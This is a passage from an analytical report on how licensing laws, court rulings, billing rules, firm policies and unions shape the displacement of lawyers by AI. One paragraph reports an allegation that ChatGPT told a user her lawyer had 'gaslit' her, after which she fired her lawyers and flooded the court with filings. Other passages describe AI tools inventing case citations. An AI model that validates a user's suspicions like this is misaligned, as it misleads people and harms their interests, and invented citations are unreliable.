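A rule can protect a task, such as reading every lease, by requiring a person to do it. A standard instead sets the result or the conditions of the work. It might require a competent lawyer to approve the report and to have enough time and information to do so properly. The three claims in favour of protection mostly support standards.

Responsibility for a piece of work requires a named person with the power to reject it, but that person need not have produced it. Independent judgement usually requires such a person too, with the freedom to give unwelcome advice. The need for independent judgement justifies protecting a task only where the task is itself to exercise judgement, as when a judge decides a case or a lawyer advises a client whether to accept a settlement. The value of good work to the people who do it is a reason for employers to design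 better jobs, but it doesn't justify a law that reserves tasks for lawyers at the public's expense.

A standard that requires a lawyer to vouch for a report can still protect the task of reading the documents in practice. If the only way to check a report on 300 leases is to reread them, the lawyer has to read all 300. Once someone finds a reliable way to verify the report by reading 30, the same standard requires only those 30. A rule that a lawyer must read every lease would still require all 300, at the client's expense.

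## How far do licences and practice rules limit displacement?

Few rules require a lawyer to do a particular task by hand. The rules on legal work fall into four groups, and each limits AI use in a different way.

| Subject of the rule | Typical requirement | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | Only licensed people may do certain tasks for others | Clients and courts, from unskilled or dishonest advisers |
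| Who must answer for it | A named professional signs or supervises the work and can lose the licence | Clients who need redress, and judges who rely on what lawyers file |
| Who may own the firm | In most American states, only lawyers | Lawyers' advice, from pressure by investors |
| What the firm may charge | Reasonable fees, and no billing for hours that nobody worked | Clients, who can't see how long the work took |

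### Unauthorised practice in the United States

Each American state defines the practice of law for itself and bars people without a licence from practising it for others. Lawyers call a breach of this ban unauthorised practice. People may still represent themselves.

The ban on practising law without a licence is newer than the legal profession. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana gave it to every voter in 1851, according to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent because the licensing law protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began doing legal work without lawyers and became a more powerful competitor to the profession. Illinois barred them from selling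 legal services in 1917. By then the ban protected lawyers' income as well as their clients.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in federal court in Chicago, is among the first cases to test whether these laws apply to chatbots. Nippon, an insurer, says it settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the settlement barred her from reopening the case. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT answered that he had, so she fired her lawyers and went back to court with the chatbot's help. The complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, followed by a new lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

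Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). The case was still pending in October.

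The claim that OpenAI practised law without a licence depends on who did the legal work. If ChatGPT was a tool, like a book of legal forms, then Dela Torre wrote her own filings, as the law allows. But if OpenAI supplied the drafting as a service, it resembles an unlicensed friend who wrote the motions for her, and Kalish thinks a claim against such a friend would be easy to win. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that widens access to justice, but also argues that software which predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. Kalish sees a contradiction, though a book of forms can also be useful without intending anything. Nippon's better reply is that OpenAI, the company it is suing, is responsible for its product and for how it trained the model.

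The judge may leave the main point undecided. Nippon relies on a statute aimed at unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which seems to fit better. Either way, the facts do not show that lawyers lost much work. Dela Torre's lawyer had already told her that nothing more could be done, and Nippon then had to respond to dozens of filings.

#### New York's bill and Colorado's policy

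A New York bill, S7263, would bar chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop unlicensed people from giving, according to the law firm Dechert. The ban would cover medicine and engineering as well as law, and anyone harmed could sue the business that runs the chatbot. The bill's title refers to "impersonating" professionals, but Bloomberg Law's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that it reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess what information chatbots may lawfully give.

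The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent it back to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and the legislature adjourned in the first week of that month (MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026)). The bill lapses when the two-year session closes at the end of December, so its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

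Other states are more permissive towards legal software. In September 2025 Colorado's lawyer regulator adopted a policy of giving low priority to unauthorised-practice cases against developers of legal help tools, according to ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The policy initially lasts three years and applies to developers who work under lawyers' supervision and disclose that they are not lawyers. Texas went further in the late 1990s. After a court held that a company selling legal forms on software had broken the law, legislators exempted software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer. Alaska punishes unauthorised practice only when someone claims to be a lawyer and meets other conditions, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace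 technology*.

Unclear rules probably deter small specialist developers more than the companies behind general chatbots. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Rethinking Unauthorized Practice of Law in the Age of AI* points out that a warning letter can be enough to make a service leave a market. A committee of the Utah State Courts (2026) heard that New York's bill could close two tools for tenants, one for reporting bad housing conditions and one for recovering deposits. General chatbots have remained available across the country, and people without lawyers have used them to write federal complaints. The current ban may therefore do more to stop supervised housing tools than unsupervised general chatbots.

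### Reserved work in England and Wales

Because legal advice is not a reserved activity in England and Wales, a company can sell AI advice there without a licence. The government encourages this. Rose (2026) reports in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* that the government recently gave four examples of companies using AI to widen access to justice, three of them unregulated. Of those three, one helps with divorce, another helps with employment disputes, and the third explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents.

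People who rely directly on an AI tool have less protection than a solicitor's clients. The Legal Services Board warns in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that they may have no professional oversight or complaints process. It proposes minimum guarantees, including accuracy, human oversight and redress for harm. Richard Orpin, the Board's chief executive, also wants a review of the six reserved legal activities, according to Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief*.

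#### Mazur and delegated work

The *Mazur* case arose from a claim for unpaid fees that a law firm employee without a practising certificate had been running. In September 2025 the High Court ruled that unlicensed staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but would commit a crime if they conducted it themselves, even under supervision.

Many experienced people had worked this way for years, including members of CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, who often qualify through work without becoming solicitors. *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*, by CILEX's lawyers, Miller and Nelson (2026), reports that personal injury firms had to change how they operated and that law centres, which give free advice, had to reorganise at short notice. A strict licence had moved work from unlicensed staff to solicitors without any automation.

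On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the earlier ruling in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP*. It held that unlicensed staff may carry out any litigation task for a licensed person who remains responsible for it and supervises them properly. Some tasks need approval in advance, but for routine ones, regular meetings and a check of sample work may be enough.

Checking a sample of a worker's output takes less time than checking all of it, but it often misses rare mistakes. Suppose a paralegal sends 300 letters and six contain a serious mistake. A solicitor who reads 30 of them at random has about a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six. If 30 letters were bad, the chance would be above 95%, so sampling is much better at catching a careless worker. *Mazur* was about people, but firms will probably argue that they can supervise software the same way. Sampling works worst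 for a tool that makes rare errors across thousands of letters.

#### Garfield and other AI law firms

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Before authorising it, the SRA checked how it would control quality, protect confidentiality and manage conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, where invented citations are a known risk, and it needs the client's approval for every step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces.

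A lawyer checks the documents that Garfield's language models draft. Philip Young, Garfield's chief executive, says the lawyer rarely changes anything and that the human check may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit" (Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*). Young has a commercial interest in removing the check. Rare corrections could mean that the drafts are good or that the lawyer has stopped reading them closely, and the only way to find out is to plant errors and see whether the lawyer catches them.

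Garfield had five employees when the SRA authorised it, according to the Law Gazette. It probably takes little work from solicitors, because many creditors would not have hired one for a small claim, where the winner usually can't recover much in legal fees. The SRA has since authorised LawFairy, which mostly applies fixed rules to immigration cases and flags those that need human judgement. LawFairy completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss national's visa application, in November 2026 (Rose, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, 2026). Another approved firm, Conclusive Legal, opened the same month, offering fixed-price litigation (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026).

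England's licensing rules let AI firms do reserved work if they employ or engage solicitors who answer for the results. This provides far fewer jobs than having solicitors do the work themselves.

### Illinois reserves therapy for people

Illinois has gone further in regulating therapy. Since August 2025, state law has barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing, and for some supporting work such as preparing notes. AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans without a licensed professional's review and approval. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

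This law requires a therapist to do the work, not only sign off on it. A therapist with 25 one-hour sessions a week must still spend 25 hours with clients, however good the software becomes. If AI halves ten hours of weekly paperwork, the therapist could spend the five hours saved on more clients. A clinic might then need fewer therapists for the same number of clients, but the law limits the reduction to about one-seventh (5 of 35 hours).

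The boundary is easier to draw in therapy than in law, because the conversation is a large part of what a therapy client buys, while much of a lawyer's work is reading and writing that the client never sees. The Illinois law can't stop someone from confiding in a general chatbot that does not claim to offer therapy. Some people who would have used a cheap AI service will see a therapist instead, but others will turn to a general chatbot or get no help.

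### Who must answer for the work?

The American Bar Association, the country's largest lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It is advisory, since state courts make the binding rules. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to AI, and covers fees and communication with clients, as Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice* notes. Lawyers may use AI but must check its output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found it accurate may not need to read the whole set by hand.

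In that example, if reading 300 leases takes 100 hours and testing the tool on 30 takes ten, the opinion could allow a firm to cut 90 hours of junior lawyers' reading. California may take a stricter line. A proposed comment to its conduct rules would require lawyers to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use for a client, according to Daily Journal's *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*. Read literally, the comment would require lawyers to check every clause the tool reports, but not necessarily to search for clauses it missed, which takes far longer.

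#### Ayinde and invented citations

*Ayinde*, a June 2025 English judgment, dealt with two cases in which lawyers had filed false citations. In a claim against a London council, a barrister had cited cases that did not exist. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on the client's own research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The court ruled that lawyers are responsible for checking such material, whether a person or an AI tool produced it, and that judges should usually report lawyers who file false citations to their regulator.

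Invented citations have continued to reach courts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal, and some investigations are still open. Its warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), cites later cases and reminds supervisors that they can be in breach of the rules when a junior's false citation reaches a court. An Illinois appeals court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs contained citations and quotations invented by AI (Law360's *Ill. Atty Sanctioned For AI Slop In Starbucks Bias Suit*). By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide about invented material, many involving people without lawyers.

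These counts include only mistakes that someone noticed and reported, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They show, however, that the threat of discipline has not stopped lawyers from filing unchecked work.

#### A signature does not set the number of juniors

The SRA requires every firm to have a supervising lawyer with at least three years' experience in practice, but it sets no minimum number of associates, trainees or paralegals.

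Suppose a firm handles 300 similar cases a year, and each person works 1,500 hours. Before AI, each case takes 40 hours of junior work and five hours of checking by a senior lawyer. With AI, the junior work falls to ten hours, but the checking rises to six because the senior lawyer trusts the drafts less.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers needed | 1 | 1.2 |
| Juniors needed | 8 | 2 |
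| Total | 9 | 3.2 |

The duty to check has increased senior work by a fifth, while junior work has fallen by three-quarters. To keep all eight juniors, the firm would need four times as many cases, which would also require 4.8 senior lawyers.

The duty to check AI work slows displacement when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If a senior lawyer needed 40 hours to verify each AI draft, the firm would have no reason to use AI. This protection weakens as AI output gets easier to check, for example when each statement links to the page it came from.

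### Who may own a law firm?

Most American states bar non-lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees. The rule is meant to keep investors from pressing lawyers to settle cheaply or sell clients services they don't need. It may also slow investment in AI. Suppose a firm's 50 partners could spend $10 million on AI software that saves $2.5 million a year. Each would pay $200,000 and gain $50,000 a year, so a partner who retires in three years would lose $50,000 and might vote against it. An outside investor could sell its stake at any time for a price that reflects future savings.

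Arizona dropped its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021. Firms with outside owners, which the state calls alternative business structures, need a state licence and a lawyer responsible for compliance. Arizona had licensed more than a hundred by 2025, including one owned by KPMG. In 2020 Utah opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved providers may have outside owners or use software and people without law licences to give legal help. Utah collects data on these services to decide what rules to adopt.

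In 2022, Stanford researchers studied both states' early experience and found no evidence of substantial harm to consumers. They also found that lawyers were still central to most of the new providers. Utah later tightened its entry conditions, and the number of participants fell. These results are reassuring about quality but are weak evidence about jobs, because there were few providers and most began before capable generative AI existed.

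Letting non-lawyers own law firms may change less than it seems. A traditional partnership can rent AI from an investor-funded company such as Harvey, so the ownership ban delays only firms that would build their own systems. England has licensed firms with outside owners for more than a decade, and the number of practising solicitors there has kept growing. Ownership rules matter more to new entrants such as Garfield, whose founders, a City lawyer and a quantum physicist, could not own a law firm together in most American states.

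### What may a firm charge?

American lawyers who bill by the hour may not charge for hours they didn't work, and Opinion 512 applies this rule to AI. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes giving a tool the information for a court document, the client pays only for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft. The opinion adds that a firm may be overcharging if it keeps the same fixed fee for work that AI has made much faster.

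The rule protects clients, but it also affects jobs. If AI cuts a ten-hour task billed at $500 an hour to seven hours, the fee falls from $5,000 to $3,500, and the client gets the whole saving. Lower fees can bring in more work, so a strictly enforced rule could protect employment where clients respond strongly to price, but it can't prevent a fall in hours where they don't.

Firms can get around the rule against billing for hours nobody worked. The firm in the example could raise its rate to $714 an hour and charge about $5,000 for seven hours. It could also agree fixed prices, as Conclusive Legal does, and keep some of the saving as long as the fee remains reasonable. The rule may also delay the adoption of AI, because a partner who can't bill for saved hours has little reason to save them. That delay protects associates' hours at the client's expense, but only until a competitor offers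 a lower price.

### What does licensing do to prices, quality and employment?

Economists have studied occupational licensing mainly by comparing American states, because many occupations require a licence in some states but not in others. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated in 2019 that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas also found lower employment in licensed occupations, along with higher wages and longer hours for the people working in them. They estimated that licensing reduces the value that workers and consumers gain from an occupation by 12% on average.

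Licensing raises prices more reliably than it improves quality. A 2015 White House review found that it raised prices in nine of eleven studies but improved quality in only two of twelve. However, Kleiner and Soltas estimate that consumers' greater willingness to pay for licensed workers offsets about 80% of the higher prices, which suggests that clients see some value in a licence even when researchers can't measure it.

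The evidence about lawyers is thin. Every state licenses them, so researchers cannot compare states with and without licensing. Kyle Rozema instead studied lawyers in states that have let graduates of local law schools practise without a bar exam. Those graduates were about as likely as other lawyers to face public discipline in their first ten years, and only slightly more likely later. Discipline is a crude measure of quality, since most poor advice never leads to a complaint.

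These studies compare licensed people with unlicensed people, not with software. They still suggest that licences are a poor way to preserve jobs, because licensed occupations tend to be smaller and better paid. A strict licence could protect current lawyers' pay for a time, but higher prices also give clients more reason to try a chatbot.

### Which rules slow displacement?

Rules slow displacement most when they require a person to perform the act itself. In law, court hearings come closest to this. Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* that a judge who caught a lawyer using a chatbot to answer questions during a hearing has barred lawyers from composing live answers with AI in her court. Such bans, together with the rule that only licensed people may speak for others in court, ensure that people still conduct hearings. They protect only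 a small part of the profession's work, because court work is a small share of large firms' billed hours and AI can still help lawyers prepare for it.

Unauthorised-practice laws mostly change who does legal work. They can stop a company from selling legal help, but its would-be customers may go to court alone or do nothing instead of hiring a lawyer. They generally let companies do their own legal work, including using AI for their own contracts, which limits how much the laws slow displacement in business law. They also let a law firm replace its juniors' work with software if a licensed lawyer takes responsibility.

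Making lawyers answerable for the work moves tasks from juniors to senior lawyers, and it slows job losses only while checking stays expensive. A regulator that wanted to protect junior jobs could require a second person to review each document, or limit how many cases one solicitor may supervise. Either rule would raise clients' bills, so the regulator would need evidence that the extra checking catches enough serious errors to justify the cost.

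Any protection that depends on a list of reserved tasks can also disappear quickly. Legal Futures reports that ministers in England and Wales can add or remove reserved activities on the Legal Services Board's recommendation, without a new Act of Parliament. Someone choosing a legal career now can't assume that a task reserved to lawyers today will still be reserved when they qualify.

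## What can professional bodies, firms and staff do about how AI is used?

Licensing rules determine who is responsible for legal work, but firms can still decide how many people do it and what tasks those people have. Partners, clients, professional bodies and staff can influence these decisions without a change in the law. The way professions handled earlier technology gives some idea of how they are likely to handle AI.

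### How firms moved the line around professional work

Faulconbridge and colleagues studied boundary work in England between 2018 and 2020. They began with 34 interviews and 876 articles and reports, then interviewed 51 people at law and accounting firms that were introducing AI. They focused on mid-sized firms that had corporate clients and revenues of £25 million to £250 million. The AI tools of the time mainly searched and sorted. Kira, for example, picked out important clauses in contracts, and InFlo looked for problem transactions in a company's accounts.

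They found four kinds of boundary work:

| Kind | What firms did |
|---|---|
| Defending | Gave up tasks that AI did well and insisted that people must do the rest |
| Creating | Sold new services that AI made possible, such as checking every transaction in an audit instead of a sample |
| Negotiating | Brought in data scientists, project managers and other technologists and shared work with them |
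| Coalescing | Changed the firm's own structure, including who could rise to the top of it |

One kind of change often led to another. Lawyers who no longer had to read every contract had time to sell more advice. That advice depended on technologists, so firms had to hire them and offer them careers, which was awkward in partnerships where usually only lawyers became partners.

Firms protected the work partners valued most partly by giving up work that juniors did. A law firm's innovation manager justified handing tasks to AI by saying "it's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer". Faulconbridge and colleagues conclude that professions are changing rather than ending, but we learn more from their interviews about the people who ran the change than about those who lost tasks. Of the 51 people in the main round, 18 were partners or directors, 17 managed or worked in technology and operations,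 and only 16 were other lawyers and accountants.

Faulconbridge's later paper, *Trajectories of legal work in the context of machine learning AI*, draws on more than 70 interviews from 2018 to 2024. He describes a "mediated evolution", in which technology changes legal work but the profession's habits and institutions steer the change and slow it down. Partners have a lot of freedom in how they work, so a firm has to persuade them to use a tool, and they worried about their liability if it missed something. Many firms' documents were also too disorganised for AI to learn from, and lawyers didn't know whether clients had agreed to this use.

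Firms often adopted AI in one team at a time, mainly to cut costs. Lawyers used it to collect and summarise information, but few relied on it to decide what the information meant or what the client should do. Some firms went further. Lawyers at one firm analysed documents from a large retailer's employment disputes, identified the branches most at risk and advised the retailer on preventing more disputes.

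### Do these findings hold after ChatGPT?

The boundary study ended before ChatGPT came out, as its researchers point out in *How are professionals adapting to the impacts of artificial intelligence?* (Journal of Management Studies). The later paper covers the first year or so of generative AI in law firms, when firms were still hesitant to adopt it. It cites a 2023 survey in which half of Britain's 50 largest law firms were not considering generative AI.

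Law firms are no longer slow to adopt AI. All 40 of the large American firms that described their technology for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) had AI tools made for legal work in 2025. In a survey by LexisNexis, which sells such tools, only 6% of lawyers said they didn't use AI at all (LexisNexis' *Scaling up*). Firms adopt it mainly because of competition, according to Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). Partners have less power to delay than they had in 2020, because a firm that waits may lose clients to one that doesn't.

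Reorganising a firm takes longer than buying software. LexisNexis' *Integrating AI into legal workflows* found that only 17% of legal professionals said AI was part of their team's strategy and operations. Barristers, who mostly work for themselves, are more cautious than firms. Research in 2025 for the Bar Standards Board, their regulator in England and Wales, found that most preferred to "wait and see". Mediated evolution still seems useful for explaining how firms change, but much less useful for explaining whether lawyers use AI.

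Firms reserved judgement for people, but that division is harder to defend now that AI agents can write a whole memo with a recommendation. Rose (2026) reports in *Susskind* that Richard Susskind thinks lawyers are wrong to expect the need for human judgement to protect them. Even the best agents still fail most of Harvey's tasks under the all-pass rule, so lawyers can still argue for reserving some work for people, but they have to keep revising which work that is.

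Faulconbridge's strongest argument for a lasting human role is about what he calls relational expertise. A lawyer may know how a particular judge or opponent tends to behave, which isn't written down anywhere, or may be able to persuade a frightened client to accept an unwelcome settlement. The legal benchmarks barely test these abilities, so they can't show whether he is right. Partners have more of both than new associates do.

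### What is good work design?

Anna Thomas, a former employment barrister, co-founded the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, in 2018. The Institute argues for "good work design", in which an employer that introduces AI redesigns people's tasks, responsibilities and learning together. For example, a firm that buys software to take over part of an associate's job, such as reading 300 leases, would also decide which leases the associate still reads, who can overrule the software, who is responsible for a missed clause, and how the associate will learn to recognise a dangerous clause.

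The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) studied AI at eight employers with the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources staff. Its *'A People Challenge, Not a Tech One'* (2026) reports that adoption was stronger where employers involved staff in decisions, and that employers who left staff out got little use out of their tools. Some employers also fell into an "efficiency trap", saving time on one process but overlooking the extra output and pressure that came with it.

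One of the eight was an international law firm that the researchers call LegalCo. According to the CIPD, the firm's leaders promised not to use AI to cut support roles. Nobody could use the firm's AI assistant without completing training, a person had to check everything it produced, and the firm reserved some tasks for people. A group of lawyers, business staff and senior leaders met every two weeks to adjust the plan.

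After a year, LegalCo's juniors drafted and reviewed documents faster and worked more independently, though the firm worried that they might not learn to draft well themselves. Lawyers' workloads rose because they had to answer more messages from opponents, who were writing them with AI. Cheaper legal work for one side had again created work for the other, and it was not the interesting work that AI companies had promised. Some disputes also became more bitter and harder to settle.

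The evidence for good work design is suggestive at best. With only eight employers and no comparison group, it can't establish that involving staff caused the better results, since managers who consult their staff may be better managers in other ways. The researchers also only observed LegalCo, rather than testing a change of their own there.

The Institute's research for the Mayor of London covers many more employers. The Greater London Authority's *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor’s AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) describes a survey in which about 40% of organisations reported higher output, a similar share reported no change and about a fifth reported a fall. Entry-level hiring was broadly stable, and firms that reported a change were more likely to have added entry-level roles than cut them. The Institute is therefore more worried about what junior jobs will involve than about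 how many there will be. It is also surveying legal professionals with the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, but has not published results.

Law firms don't seem well prepared to redesign jobs. The British law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that, of all the sectors it surveyed, law gave the most priority to technology over developing its workforce and leaned furthest towards short-term planning. Other employers struggle too. In a CIPD survey of more than 1,300 senior leaders and human resources staff, respondents were more confident in their skills than in their ability to use them to redesign work around AI.

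### How many lawyers use unapproved tools?

A firm can't design work around AI tools it doesn't know its staff are using. The Institute found widespread concern about such "shadow AI" in the legal sector. In a survey reported in Access Legal's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* (2026), 59% of British solicitors, legal executives and paralegals admitted using unapproved tools, such as the free version of ChatGPT, for client work. Access Legal says a recent tribunal decision, *Munir*, confirmed that doing this breaches confidentiality and permanently gives up legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice from the other side.

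Artificial Lawyer's *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* (2026) disagrees about how common unapproved AI use is. The trade website sees little of it in client work at major firms, because lawyers who were caught would lose their jobs. But it relies on its own observations, and people who fear dismissal hide what they do. Access Legal sells software to law firms and surveyed only 200 people, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. The two accounts could also describe different workplaces, since large firms can afford approved tools and their lawyers have less need of free ones.

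A ban may make the problem worse if it leaves staff with no good alternative. A paralegal with 40 letters to write by Friday saves hours by using a free chatbot, while the firm bears most of the risk. Paying for a subscription to an approved tool removes much of that temptation.

### Who pays for each option, and who can enforce it?

Several options are available without new law, and each has a different weak point.

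| Option | Who bears the cost | Who can enforce it | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional body's guidance | Lawyers, in time spent checking | Nobody directly, though a regulator or court may treat it as good practice | Clients can use unregulated providers |
| Firm policy that keeps tasks for people | The firm, or its clients if fees rise | The firm's managers, who can also drop it | A rival without the policy can charge less |
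| Fixed fees | The firm if work overruns, the client if it finishes early | Client and firm, through their contract | A rival can quote a lower fee |
| Client's instructions on AI | The client, if a ban means more hours | The client, by refusing to pay or moving its work | Staff can ignore instructions if the client can't detect AI use |
| Union agreement | The employer, and sometimes its clients or funders | The union, usually through arbitration | Clients can use employers without a union |

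#### Guidance from professional bodies

The Bar Council updated its guidance on generative AI in November 2025, after High Court cases on the subject, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. Under the guidance, as under the *Ayinde* judgment, barristers are responsible for their work whatever tool they use. Such guidance is probably most useful to people who practise alone or in small firms and have no compliance department to tell them which tools are safe.

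There is little evidence that guidance changes what lawyers do. False citations, for example, still reach the courts. The Law Gazette reports that in a British and Irish survey by Clio, a software company, 89% of legal professionals said they used AI, but only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer telling them so. Some clients may have forgotten, and others may have had work done without AI, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

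Professional bodies also can't easily use guidance to protect jobs. In 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* that a bar association's minimum fees broke competition law. An agreement among firms to employ a certain number of juniors per partner, or to avoid using AI for some tasks in order to keep fees up, would probably face a similar challenge.

#### Keeping some tasks for people

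A firm can decide for itself that people will do certain tasks, as LegalCo did, but it may have to charge more than its rivals. Suppose a document takes seven hours to write by hand and 2.5 hours with AI, including checks and repairs. A firm that produces 100 documents with AI needs 250 hours. If it reserves 20 of them for people, it needs 340 hours:

(80 × 2.5) + (20 × 7) = 200 + 140 = 340

At $500 an hour, the policy costs $45,000, or 36% more. Some clients will pay that for personal letters or sensitive advice. For routine documents, clients are more likely to choose a cheaper firm, unless the firm with the policy absorbs the extra cost as an investment in its staff.

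The policy is easiest to keep where clients are paying for a person's involvement. LegalCo found that a polished AI draft could "sound like AI" and lose its personal touch. Firms have a commercial reason to have staff write condolence letters or deliver bad news in person. This kind of policy therefore needs little enforcement, but it also protects few jobs.

#### Fees that don't depend on hours

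Fixed fees lead a partner to see an associate's hour as a cost instead of income. At the imaginary firm described earlier, an associate's time sells for $500 an hour and costs about $167 in salary. In this example, AI cuts the associate time needed for a matter from 100 hours to 70. The table assumes that the 30 saved hours no longer cost the firm anything on this matter, because it employs fewer associates or gives them other paid work.

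| | Fee | Salary cost | Left for overhead and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $16,700 | $33,300 |
| With AI, hourly billing | $35,000 | $11,700 | $23,300 |
| With AI, fixed fee of $50,000 | $50,000 | $11,700 | $38,300 |
| With AI, fixed fee of $45,000 | $45,000 | $11,700 | $33,300 |

Under hourly billing, using AI on this matter costs the firm $10,000. With a fixed fee of $45,000, the firm is no worse off and the client saves $5,000. Fixed fees therefore remove a partner's main financial reason to resist AI.

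Fixed fees also remove a reason to keep associates busy. An unnecessary hour of an associate's time brings in $500 under hourly billing, if the client will pay for it, but costs the firm $167 under a fixed fee. A firm that moves to fixed fees may therefore cut junior hours sooner, unless it uses the time for new services or training. Competition limits how long firms can keep the savings, because a rival with the same tools can offer to handle the matter for $40,000. Nobody seems to have compared junior hiring at firms that charge fixed fees with hiring at similar firms that bill by the hour.

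#### Clients' instructions

Large companies often give their law firms written instructions on staffing and billing, and these can cover AI too. A client may forbid the firm to use AI, demand that it use AI to cut bills, or ask it to say when it has used AI. These companies have much more bargaining power than an individual with one divorce or house purchase, because they can take a lot of work elsewhere.

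A client that bans AI has to rely on the firm's honesty, because it can't see how a lawyer wrote a memo. The client might ask for records of which tools the firm used on its documents, but those records won't show whether an associate used a chatbot on a personal phone. The lawyers Faulconbridge interviewed worried about introducing AI into relationships with clients, and some firms sent technologists to client meetings to explain how their tools worked.

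Clients' instructions do not reliably protect jobs, because clients have no particular interest in how many juniors a firm employs. Some companies have long refused to pay for first-year associates. A company that fears a leak may forbid its law firm to use AI, which preserves hours of junior work, but it may lift the ban once it trusts the software.

#### Union agreements

A union agreement can make an employer's promise binding. LegalCo's leaders have promised staff that support staff won't lose their jobs because of AI. If a union contract included that promise, the union could take a breach to an arbitrator.

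In the best-known example, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won rules on AI in the contract that ended its 2023 strike. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if material they are given came from AI. AI can't be credited as a writer, and a studio can't pay a writer less because it supplied an AI draft.

A rule like this last one would prevent the pay cut that translators face when they correct machine drafts. The translator in the earlier example would still earn $0.12 a word instead of $0.05. But the rule protects only writers' rates. It doesn't oblige a studio to commission as many scripts as before, and a studio that finds the rates too high can buy fewer.

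The Guild can enforce these terms because the major studios all sign its contract and need its members. Few law firms face a union with similar power. Partners own the business, and associates who hope to become partners have little reason to organise against them. Associates can leave, but Artificial Lawyer suggests that some want to move to firms with better AI, which pushes employers to adopt more of it.

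AI clauses are more promising in American legal aid organisations, where many lawyers and paralegals already belong to unions. Clients don't pay, so rivals can't win them away with lower fees. Suppose an office has 20 staff who help 2,000 people a year, and AI saves 15% of their time. The office could help the same number of people with 17 staff, but if a union agreement prevents layoffs, all 20 could help about 2,350 people (2,000 ÷ 0.85). Most low-income Americans' legal needs go unmet, so there should be enough work for all 20, and a ban on AI layoffs would cost the office nothing beyond its existing budget. The main threat to these jobs is a cut in that budget, which an AI clause can't prevent.

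Staff without a union depend on their employer's willingness to consult them. In a survey of 1,227 people for the Greater London Authority, 44% of employees said their employer had not consulted them before making decisions about AI. The Mayor has accepted his taskforce's proposal for a partnership in which employers, workers and educators would redesign jobs together, according to IFOW's *AI and Jobs Taskforce*. Officials from two union bodies sat on the taskforce. But London's government has no power over employment law, so firms can stay out of the partnership if they don't want to consult their staff.

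## How will junior lawyers learn if AI does junior work?

Law firms have trained new lawyers mostly by giving them work billed to clients. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, says junior work has always served two purposes, billing and training. If AI does that work, a firm loses both the fees that paid for the training and the tasks juniors learned from.

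### What did routine work teach?

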